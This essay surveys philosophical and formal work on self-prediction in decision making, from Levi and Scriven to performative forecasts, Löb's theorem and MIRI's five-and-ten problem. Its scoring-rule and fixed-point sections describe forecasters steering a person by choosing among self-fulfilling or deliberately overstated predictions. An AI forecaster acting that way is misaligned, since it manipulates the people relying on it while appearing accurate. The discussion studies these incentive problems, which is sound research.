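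Liu and Price think that deliberation about what to do also differs more deeply from detective work. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examining your own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this transparency and thinks it applies to choice too, since you answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. If a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today, you can answer the second question only by answering the first. A phone that knew your habits, however, could make a forecast while you were still thinking. Liu and Price don't object to others calling you and the phone a single agent with an act credence, but they prefer not to, because the phone isn't responsible for what you decide.

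They conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly agree. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't, but neither thinks that a deliberating agent should settle what it will do by looking at evidence about its own behavior. This seems right about Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Suppose the woman has until the evening to decide about the job, but has to reserve a moving van by noon. The reservation costs $20 and will save her $100 if she moves, so she should make it if her friend's forecast puts the chance that she takes the job above 20%.

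On the strong thesis, while she is deliberating she has no probability for taking the job, and so none for needing a van. Levi could reply that the evening's decision is a later choice, which she may predict. But then the ban on assigning probabilities to her own acts applies only at the very end of her deliberation, and she can use the forecast until then.

### Professor Procrastinate and later choices

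Levi allows forecasts of later choices, and so does Spohn in his later work. Professor Procrastinate can therefore legitimately use his forecast that he won't write the review, because he accepts or declines today and would write it later. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 because the editor can ask someone else, and accepting without ever writing it is worth 0. If the probability that he will write it is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6.

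White thinks calculations like this are often acceptable. If you are usually cruel to your mother on the phone, it may be better to email her on Mother's Day than to call. The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that predicting a choice that is up to you is a way of evading responsibility for it. White replies that you can doubt that a resolution you make now will last and still accept that you will be responsible for what you say on the phone.

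But White also thinks that calculating expected value permits too much. Suppose a doctor has put a man on a strict diet. The man expects to give it up before it does any good, so he sees no point in refusing an extra-cheese pizza today. His forecast may well be correct, but White would rule out his reasoning with an "anti-opportunism constraint", which lets you use a forecast of your own failings to limit the damage, but not to gain benefits that you would have to give up if you were stronger-willed. Procrastinate can decline the review so that the editor finds someone reliable. He can't accept it and then book a holiday for the weeks he needs to write it, reasoning that he wouldn't have written it anyway.

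Hieronymi identifies a slightly different fault, arguing that when you plan for second best, you should not act on reasons you would reject if you could count on yourself. Hieronymi's April 2026 draft is mainly about happier cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. For example, a whistleblower who is certain her resolve will hold can count this among her reasons for speaking up.

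Some of the happy cases involve a present choice. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you are certain too because you trust your friend's judgment. You haven't decided yet, and you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you think it through and the reasons become clearer, your confidence in the forecast can only grow. In a variant of the brain-chip case, you pay the neuroscientists to make you decide at 7:30 every morning to go for a walk. One cold morning, shortly before 7:30, you decide to stay on the couch. You are still confident that you will change your mind at 7:30, and you do.

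If either case is possible, even the weak thesis is false, because you are certain what you will choose and still have to choose it. Levi would have to say that you never had the option of not adopting. The adoption case is more convincing because it needs only a trusted friend. Hieronymi accepts that a decision can be answered yes or no, but denies that you have to be uncertain which answer you will give. You can settle whether two times two is four without seriously considering that it might not be.

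### Using a forecast of the choice in front of you

Suppose an agent has an accurate forecast of the choice it is making now, and getting the forecast took little effort. Levi and his critics agree that the agent can believe the forecast without contradicting itself. Spohn, Joyce and White agree that it can't treat the mere fact that it will probably do A as a reason to do A. But if the agent doesn't know which option is worth 10 and which is worth 8, the forecast can be evidence about that.

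The break-even rule for copying forecasts treats a forecast of your choice as evidence about which option is better. If the forecast has a probability q = 0.95 of being correct and deliberation always finds the better option, a forecast of A makes it 95% likely that A is better.

That 95% is the probability that A is the better option, not an act credence, which is the agent's credence that it will do A. Once the agent resolves to copy the forecast, it can be almost certain that it will do A, however good or bad the forecaster is. The probability that A is better stays at 95%. Spohn's argument shows that the near-certainty is no reason to choose A, but it does not count against using the 95%.

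The difference is easy to miss because a single forecast can supply both numbers. A forecast based only on the woman's habit of accepting offers is good enough for reserving the van, but not for judging the job. The break-even rule also assumes that the agent won't do the opposite of what the forecast predicts, and that the forecast isn't a proof, since a proof would give the other option a probability of zero.

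## Telling someone what they are about to do

An agent's payoffs determine whether it does the opposite of what a forecast predicts. Suppose taking the job is worth 10 to the woman and turning it down is worth 8. Her friend tells her which she will do, and she may also care about proving him wrong.

When a predictor tells someone what she is about to do, the announcement becomes an input to her decision. A fixed point is an announcement that is still correct after she has responded to it.

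| Her attitude to surprising him | Told "you will take it" | Told "you will turn it down" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising him is worth 3 to her | Turns it down (8 + 3 beats 10) | Takes it (10 + 3 beats 8) | None |
| She doesn't care | Takes it (10 beats 8) | Takes it (10 beats 8) | One: "you will take it" |
| Surprising him costs her 3 | Takes it (10 beats 8 − 3) | Turns it down (8 beats 10 − 3) | Two: either announcement |

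If surprising her friend is worth 3 to her, she is a contrary agent, and no prediction he tells her about the job can be correct. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such a person "contrapredictive". His condition is that surprise is worth more than the gap between the best and the worst option, which is 2 here. If surprise is worth less than that, she ignores the prediction, unless she dislikes surprising him enough to do what he predicted.

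Designers can also program an agent to be contrary, as with the chicken rule, which makes an agent act against its own proofs about what it will do.

### Working out a forecast in order to defy it

Scriven thought that a contrary agent could defeat even a prediction it is never told. His predictor reasons from information about the agent, including general laws and particular facts. The agent knows this information too and can work out what follows from it before it has to choose.

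Suppose the information implies that the woman will take the job. She works this out, realizes that the predictor has reached the same conclusion, and turns the job down. The information implied something false, so it contains a mistake. Accurate information therefore can't imply anything about which option she will choose, and learning more about her doesn't help the predictor as long as she learns it too.

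The predictor may still guess correctly, or have data that the agent doesn't know about. Scriven advises a predictor with secret data to save it until a lot is at stake, because the agent will become suspicious once the data is used. An agent that doesn't know what the predictor knows can choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor a 1-in-n chance of being right.

A critic might say that Scriven has assumed what he needs to prove, since someone we knew everything about would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is only one in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least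 one prediction the psychologist would have made.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a gap in the main argument, which requires both sides to finish their calculations. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it ran out of time or computing power. If the agent doesn't finish, it never learns which forecast to defy. But each has to work through the other's calculation, so they may not both be able to finish.

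Suppose each side needs ten more steps than the other uses. The predictor needs 1,010 steps against an agent with 1,000, and the agent then needs 1,020 against that predictor. No pair of numbers lets both finish, and whoever can do more computing wins. Scriven's argument assumes that such a pair exists. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they treat the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it.

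They accept that for any predictor there could be an agent it can't predict. Scriven wanted the much stronger claim that there could be a single agent that no possible predictor could predict. He might get this by giving the agent unlimited time, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither would ever finish.

Lewis and Richardson point out that reversing the forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the agent defies the final forecast, however many times the predictor has revised it.

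Their reply seems decisive when the forecast is kept secret, but it doesn't help the friend who tells the woman his forecast, because he has saved her the work of calculating it.

### Three explanations of the paradox of predictability

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a contrary device, a box with a red light and a green light. You feed it a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. The box is easy to build, and nothing about it is random.

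In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If this intelligence has to feed its forecast into the box, the forecast will be wrong. Computing faster would not help, because the box waits for the forecast. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reviews two recent explanations. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only for an embedded predictor, one that is part of the universe it predicts. Its forecast is a physical event that affects the outcome, and the box makes the outcome the opposite of the forecast, so the forecast can't be right. A predictor outside the universe doesn't have this problem and could foresee that the embedded predictor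 will answer "red" and that the green light will then flash.

A predictor can do this from inside the universe. A bystander who sees someone type "red" can predict green, as long as nobody passes that prediction on to the box.

Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that being outside the universe makes no difference. An outside predictor still has to calculate its forecast. If a contrary agent inside the universe can do the same calculation, it can find the forecast and defy it, even if no one announces it. Gijsbers sees this as the problem Alan Turing identified in his work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a program, you could use it to build another that runs forever if it is forecast to stop and stops if it is forecast to run forever.

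According to Takács, Rummens rejected this in 2024 as a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents such as people. Gijsbers's argument does show that a complete theory of a deterministic world need not make everything in it predictable. But the argument requires an agent with enough time to do the predictor's calculation, and the woman has to reply by this evening. For an agent with a deadline, the question is again Lewis and Richardson's question of who can do more computing.

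Takács sides with Gijsbers and adds a case of self-prediction. Peter, whose brain works like a computer, reads a forecast of his own decision on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation behind the forecast is out of date, but the forecast may still be right. The woman who doesn't care about surprising her friend also learns something when he speaks, and she still takes the job.

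Ismael's explanation is that no intelligence like Laplace's could exist inside the universe. To calculate an event exactly, you have to know everything that could affect it and know that you have left nothing out. Since nothing travels faster than light, some of the influences on what happens tomorrow can't have reached you today. This explains why nobody inside the universe can predict everything, but it isn't needed to explain the box, whose wiring is simple. Ismael also points out that a forecast can interfere with what it predicts when every route from the facts to the outcome passes through the forecast, and this applies directly to the box.

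Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox needs no special solution, because it makes no sense to say that you correctly predict someone will have eggs tomorrow and that they won't have eggs because they heard your prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is logically impossible but would still prefer an explanation of why. Dorst also uses the paradox to argue that laws of nature only summarize what happens. Garrett and Joaquin's answer is probably enough for someone deciding whether to listen to a forecast.

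### Why no shortcut works for every decision

A contrary agent defeats a forecast of its behavior by hearing it and then doing something else. Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that decisions can be hard to predict even when nobody tells the agent the forecast, because simulating a decision is generally harder than making it.

Lloyd represents a decision maker, or "decider", as a program that answers yes or no. Every decider has a number, and so does every question. Each decider has a time limit that depends on the length of its inputs, and if it hasn't answered by then, its silence counts as no. The proof is a diagonal argument, which Lloyd adapts from work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965:

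1. Suppose there is a program f that takes any decider d and any question k and always works out within the time limit how d will answer k.
2. Build a new program, g. Given a question k, g uses f to find out how decider number k would answer question number k, and gives the opposite answer.
3. If f keeps to the time limit, so does g. That makes g one of the deciders, with a number of its own.
4. Give g the question that has g's own number. By design, g gives the opposite of what f predicts. But f is supposed to be right about every decider, including g. This is a contradiction, so there can be no such f.

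The argument is called diagonal because of a table that lists the deciders down the side and the questions along the top. Program g reverses the answers on the table's diagonal, where the decider and the question have the same number.

The proof assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the process behind each decision. It also assumes that the deciders include every program that keeps to the time limit, even one written only to contradict f, and it requires f to be right every time. Because g needs a few steps to reverse an answer, the proof strictly rules out only a predictor that finishes with those steps to spare. The proof measures time in computing steps, so a faster computer could still finish before the person it is simulating.

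Lloyd concludes that any general method of predicting decisions must *sometimes* take longer than the decider does. He also makes a stronger claim, that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must on average put in at least as much computing effort as we do. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows that each method is slower than some decider but doesn't establish how common such deciders are. For example, if a program counts to a billion and then answers "yes" to any question, anyone who reads its last line can predict the answer without counting.

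Lloyd's own lunches are a better example. For years he and his wife went to Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that he might order anything. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

Lloyd grants that some decisions are predictable but says there is no general way to tell which ones. He also notes that if methods are allowed to make mistakes, better ones can keep lowering the failure rate. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the kind of forecast the break-even rule requires, one that predicts a particular person's behavior, takes little effort and is usually correct.

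Ismael finds Lloyd's argument "rather peculiar" as an explanation of why people feel free, because even if you could quickly simulate your own decision, you could look at the result and do something else. This is true, but an agent that only wants to save time doesn't want to defy the result, and the amount of computing is what matters to it.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scanning a cook's apartment and brain in the evening and locking a computer in a safe to work out what he will make for breakfast. They argue that whether he chooses freely depends on whether the simulation contains counterparts of his thoughts, such as the memory of his late wife that leads him to make a particular omelette, and not on whether the computer finishes before breakfast. They conjecture but have not proved that a machine able to reproduce the output of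 any program has to go through most programs step by step. If they are right, an exact forecast of a typical agent would contain the deliberation it was supposed to replace, although someone else could do the computing.

### Announcing a probability

The friend has more options if he can announce a probability instead of "yes" or "no". In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as their reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

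Let p be the announced probability that she takes the job, and f(p) the actual probability after she has heard it. If the friend announces 0, the actual probability can't be lower than the forecast, and if he announces 1, it can't be higher. As p rises from 0 to 1, the difference f(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p, and announcing that p gives a correct forecast.

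Suppose the woman is a little contrary, and her response is

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If her friend says there is no chance that she will take the job, the probability that she takes it is 90%. If he says she is certain to, it falls to 30%. Assuming a linear relationship between these points, announcing a probability p makes the actual probability 0.9 − 0.6p. The two are equal at the fixed point, p = 0.5625, so his prediction is accurate if he announces 56.25%.

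The friend might also reach this number by trial and error, if he could keep revising the forecast. Announcing 90% lowers the probability to 36%. Announcing 36% raises it to 68.4%, and announcing that lowers it to about 49%. The swings get smaller, and the forecasts approach 56.25%, because each change in the forecast changes the probability by only 0.6 times as much. If the multiplier were above 1, the swings would grow, although the fixed point would still exist.

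Scriven objects that people's real responses to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose 55% of voters would choose a candidate if they expected her to lose, but 10% of the electorate would desert her if a published forecast put her at 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% then produces a vote of 55%, and any forecast of 50% or more produces a vote of 45%, so no published forecast can be correct. If only 3% of the electorate deserted her, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

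*Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a blog post by the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes a rebel called Bob. A machine predicts his choices with 99% accuracy when he doesn't see its forecasts. If he sees a forecast of 50% or more that he will do something, he refuses to do it, and if he sees a lower one, he does it. His probability of acting therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, and no forecast shown to him can be correct. Suppose instead that his probability of acting fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% would then be correct, but it would give him no reason to expect one option over the other.

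Scriven also claims that a contrary agent can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as definite ones. If the forecast is that the agent will choose from some group of options r% of the time, the agent can choose from that group (100 − r)% of the time instead. This fails when r is 50, because 100 − 50 is also 50. To defeat every forecast, the agent's response has to be a discontinuous function of the forecast, as Bob's is.

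The forecaster also has to know how people will respond to the forecast. Scriven points out that Simon's pollster knows how people would have voted without the poll and how they react to it, while the voters know neither. A rich voter who wanted to make the forecast wrong could pay for a second poll, work out the forecast in advance and act to upset it.

### Choosing between true forecasts

A response can also have several fixed points. Suppose the woman is easily influenced. A forecast of 30% or less gives her a 10% chance of taking the job, a forecast of 70% or more gives her a 90% chance, and her chance rises steadily in between. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are then all correct when announced.

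Her friend can now steer her without saying anything false. He can announce 10% if he wants her to stay in town, or 90% if he wants her apartment. No one can tell from his record that he is doing this, because he is equally accurate either way. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that a predictor whose announcements affect the outcome can choose among the predictions that would come true.

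Ismael imagines asking a would-be oracle which answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be true, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks people are in the same position when they make decisions. They can't be wrong about what they have decided, so they are free to choose by the results. If a person has resolved to do whatever a forecaster predicts, the forecaster has this freedom instead.

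The woman can protect herself by asking what she would do if she heard no forecast, because the answer no longer depends on which forecast her friend gives. The machine in Askell's example is good at this kind of forecast. She can test such forecasts with the same random checks that guard against a careless forecaster.

### Paying forecasters to be accurate

A forecaster with no interest in what the woman does may still steer her because of how it earns its reward. A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward according to the forecast and what then happens. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average loss is

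(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term and does best by announcing p = q. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper.

When the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more certain. With the response 0.9 − 0.6p, the effect is small. The forecaster does best by announcing about 54.5%, which makes the true probability about 57.3%. But suppose the response is 0.3 + 0.6p, as it might be for someone who tends to go along with forecasts. The only fixed point is 75%, where the average loss is 0.1875. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to 90% and cuts the loss to 0.1. A forecaster paid by this rule will therefore tell her that she is certain to take the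 job. That forecast is ten percentage points too high, and it makes her more likely to take the job than an honest forecast would.

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors studied this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), where a "performative" prediction is one that affects its own outcome. They found that the announcement with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, and in their simulations the error was often larger than 5–10%. They also showed that some scoring rules bring the best announcement as close to a fixed point as you like if the event has only two possible outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

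An exponential rule shows how the two-outcome case can work. It pays the forecaster e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if it doesn't, where p is the announced probability and k is a number the designer chooses. Suppose k = 100 and announcing p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.6p. The forecaster's expected payment is then highest at an announcement of 76.5%, which makes the true probability 75.9%. But the stakes multiply by about 2.7 with each percentage point added to the announcement, so it is hard to imagine anyone paying out on such a rule.

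Oesterheld and co-authors also considered forecasters that do not try to improve their score by influencing the outcome, and found that some other standards of optimality reward fixed points. For example, a forecaster could treat the true probability as beyond its control and announce whatever probability it observed after its last forecast. If announcing p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.6p, a first forecast of 50% would be followed by forecasts of 60%, 66% and 69.6%, which approach the correct 75%.

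This doesn't settle which fixed point the forecaster reaches when there are several. For the easily influenced woman, a first forecast of 40% leads to 30% and then 10%, while a first forecast of 60% leads to 70% and then 90%. Her chance of taking the job depends on where the forecaster happened to start, even though nobody is trying to steer her.

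## The five-dollar and ten-dollar bills: an agent that finds a proof of its own choice

The woman's friend could be wrong about the job, so she can still ask what would happen if she did the opposite of what he predicts. If she were a computer program that knew its own source code, she might find a proof that she will take the job, and it would then be much less clear what "if I turned it down" means.

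In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that an agent can reason about this choice without a logical mistake and still take the five.

### An agent that looks for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two programs. The world pays the agent the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent knows the code of both programs, including its own, and follows three steps:

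1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, take the five.
3. If the search finds no such proof, take the ten.

The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. Since the five doesn't pay more, you would expect it to find no such proof.

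The trouble comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. For example, "if seven is even, then ten-dollar bills are worthless" is true. Likewise, if the agent takes the five, "if I take the ten, I get zero" is true.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The usual one here is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check any proof and search for one by trying every possible list. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

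Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, so a system about numbers can also express facts about proofs. They write □P for "P has a proof". You might expect a sound system to prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true") for every P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it proves this only for statements it can prove anyway. Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

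The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself. L is the statement "if L has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it also proves that L has a proof. Combining this with L itself, it proves P. So if L has a proof, P has one too, and the system can carry out this reasoning for itself.
2. We assumed that the system proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives "if L has a proof, then P is true".
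3. That statement is L, so the system has now proved L.
4. The system can check this proof as well, so it proves that L has a proof. With L, this gives P.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Patrick LaVictoire's guide to the theorem and explains why this old result in logic matters for decisions. The theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

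### How the agent ends up with five dollars

Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get five, and if I take the ten, I get zero".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof, or another one that favors the five. Either way, it takes the five.
3. The world pays it five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
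5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The system has proved that if the agent takes the ten, it gets zero dollars, which is true only because the agent never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer won't help the agent, because the proof is valid. Experience won't help either, because the agent never learns what it would have received for taking the ten.

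A time limit is not a reliable cure. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to systems with limited memory and processing speed. (As the title suggests, the theorem can also help programs to cooperate.)

The failure depends on comparing options. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that takes any action it can prove will pay at least some fixed amount, such as $7. To take the five, it would need a proof that the five pays at least $7. It would then take the five and get $5, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. This agent only has to be right about the action it takes, while an agent that wants the best option also has to be right about the ones it rejects. This is Simon's "good enough" rule, and its usual weakness is that somebody has to know what amount is good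 enough. If the amount were $4, the agent might take the five.

### Why not just plug in each option?

The agent could ignore its own code when evaluating its options. It would replace its choice with "five", see how much it would receive, then do the same with "ten". This works for the two bills. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that a similar method would evaluate the options correctly, but wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction.

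In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent's program, the program runs twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice. An agent that changes only the choice will find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whatever the forecast was. To conclude that it should one-box, it has to change both. But it may not know where all its copies are, and some might be written in another programming language.

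An agent that searches for proofs about its own output doesn't need to find the copies of its program. It takes into account anything it can prove from "my program outputs 'one box'", including what the predictor forecast. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, presents this as a simple way to specify updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. Causal decision theorists two-box anyway, so they have less reason to search for proofs about themselves and can regard the five-and-ten problem as one their theory doesn't face.

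### What the agent has to know about its search

The agent above treats the bills differently, because it takes the five if it finds the right kind of proof and the ten otherwise. A more even-handed agent would search until it had proved a payoff for each bill, and then take the better one. A proof of P might then do no harm, because the agent could first find a proof that taking the ten pays ten dollars.

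According to Benson-Tilsen, the derivation in this case needs more than the existence of a proof of "if I take the ten, I get zero". The agent must also know that, if such a proof exists, it will find that proof before a proof of any other payoff for the ten. Without some such condition, the same argument would also work with the bills swapped, and the system would prove both that the agent takes the five and that it takes the ten.

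Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that tries short proofs first will take the ten-dollar bill, since it is very easy to prove from the world's code that taking it yields ten dollars. But this depends on the world being simple.

### A valid proof from a hostile searcher

Someone other than the agent might also choose the order of the search. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, the searcher, and checks it. If it is a valid proof that one of the bills is best, the agent takes that bill. Otherwise, the agent works out the answer for itself.

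The searcher goes through every possible proof, but delivers only a proof of X, the statement that the agent gets five if it takes the five, and gets at most five if it doesn't. If X has a proof, the searcher finds it, and the agent accepts it and takes the five. The first half of X is then true because the five pays five, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

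A proof can't be long enough to contain statements about what the agent does when given that same proof. Slepnev gets around this technical obstacle by having X refer to the searcher program instead of the proof.

Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid. A searcher that looked only for a proof that the ten is best would also find a valid one. The searcher is like the friend who could announce either a 10% or a 90% chance that the woman would take the job and be right either way. To protect itself, the agent would have to know how the searcher chose the proof.

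### The chicken rule

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, suggested that an agent should "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. This became known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports immediately whether a statement has a proof in a formal system S. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent's program outputs "one box". (A predictor with too little computing time to run the program is a harder case.) The agent's own program has three steps:

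1. If S proves that I don't take some action, take that action.
2. For each action, find a payoff that S proves I get if I take it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to prove that this agent takes one box. The first is that S proves one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. This follows from the world's code alone, because the forecast and the choice are outputs of the same program.

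The second lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved that one-boxing pays $42. It also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and both can hold only if the agent doesn't one-box, so S would prove that it doesn't. But then step 1 would make the agent one-box, and S would have proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound.

So the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. If S is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat to defy a proof of its own choice.

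Others can still predict what the agent will do. Slepnev has just predicted that it will one-box by assuming S is sound. S can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can't complete the same argument. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction, shows that a consistent system of this kind can't even prove its own consistency.

### What the rule costs

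Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also prevents an agent from saving effort by proving what it will do and then skipping the deliberation, because the proof would make it do something else. The agent could still use a friend's forecast, because a forecast is not a proof.

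The chicken rule can also distort what the agent believes about an option. Suppose the ten-dollar bill is worth $10 unless the system proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. Let R be the statement "if I take the ten, the system has proved that I won't". If the system proves R, it also proves that taking the ten pays zero. The agent then takes the five unless the chicken rule makes it take the ten, which happens only if the system has proved that the agent won't take the ten. Either way, R is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves R. The agent takes the five, although the ten would have paid $10.

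This world is contrived, since the value of a bill depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove. But it shows that the rule doesn't always give the agent a sensible idea of what would happen if it chose differently, because the agent can imagine taking the ten only by imagining that the rule has forced it to.

### Starting with the highest payoff

A spurious proof can steer an agent away from an option, but not toward one. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that reasons that it will never choose the five, so "if I choose the five, I get y" is true for any y, however large, and so it should choose the five. An agent that followed this reasoning would take the five after proving that it wouldn't, which is impossible in a sound system. A spurious proof that an option is terrible leads to no such contradiction, because the agent then doesn't take the option.

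The agent can exploit this by controlling the order of its search. Soares and Fallenstein's agent first asks its oracle whether some action provably leads to the best possible outcome. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks about the next best outcome, and so on. Suppose the system proved that the agent won't take some action. It would then also prove that if the agent takes this action, it gets the best outcome, since an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent would then have to take either that action, which contradicts the first proof, or another action that really does lead to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there are no spurious proofs to mislead it.

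This search has no separate chicken rule, but Benson-Tilsen treats it as the same strategy. He also argues that an agent of this kind has no other way to guarantee the best result. Suppose the agent has an oracle and knows its search order, and the first payoff it checks is zero for the ten and five for the five. If the system proves that the agent won't take the ten, it also proves "if I take the ten, I get zero." The agent checks that statement first, records zero for the ten and takes the five. So if the system proves that the agent won't take the ten, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves that the agent won't take the ten.

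This argument doesn't depend on the ten's real value, so the agent would leave the bill behind even if it were worth a million dollars. Benson-Tilsen generalizes the point to any number of actions and shows that starting every search at the highest possible payoff is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available payoff, whatever the payoff of each action.

The result is convincing for the agents it covers, but they are unusual. They have an oracle that makes them logically omniscient, and their payoffs depend only on the action they take, not on how they chose it. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents have to cripple their self-knowledge, and takes it as a reason to study agents that are not omniscient.

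Searching from the highest payoff down also fails when the agent judges someone else's choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "low", although "high" would pay 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The system proves that the program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that if the program did, it would get 3. If the search considers "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". Spurious proofs about the agent itself are blocked because they would lead to a contradiction, but no contradiction arises here because the other program outputs "low" whatever the agent recommends.

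### Exploring at random

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent avoids this problem by never being completely certain what it will do. An agent that is 95% sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem can have the usual difficulty within that 95%. Its uncertainty can also come from the wrong source. Suppose an agent always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It may then expect going right to be a disaster, because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. If that is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake.

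A better idea is to make the agent try every option now and then, which Demski and Garrabrant call *epsilon-exploration*. An agent that takes the five once in every hundred choices loses an average of five cents per choice, but it learns what it gets for taking each bill. Exploration does much more harm when one of the options is dangerous, such as driving off a cliff.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about other occasions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This rule is a version of the chicken rule for probabilities.

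Exploration also gives misleading results when other people respond to what the agent usually does. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant who steals as a policy won't get the job.

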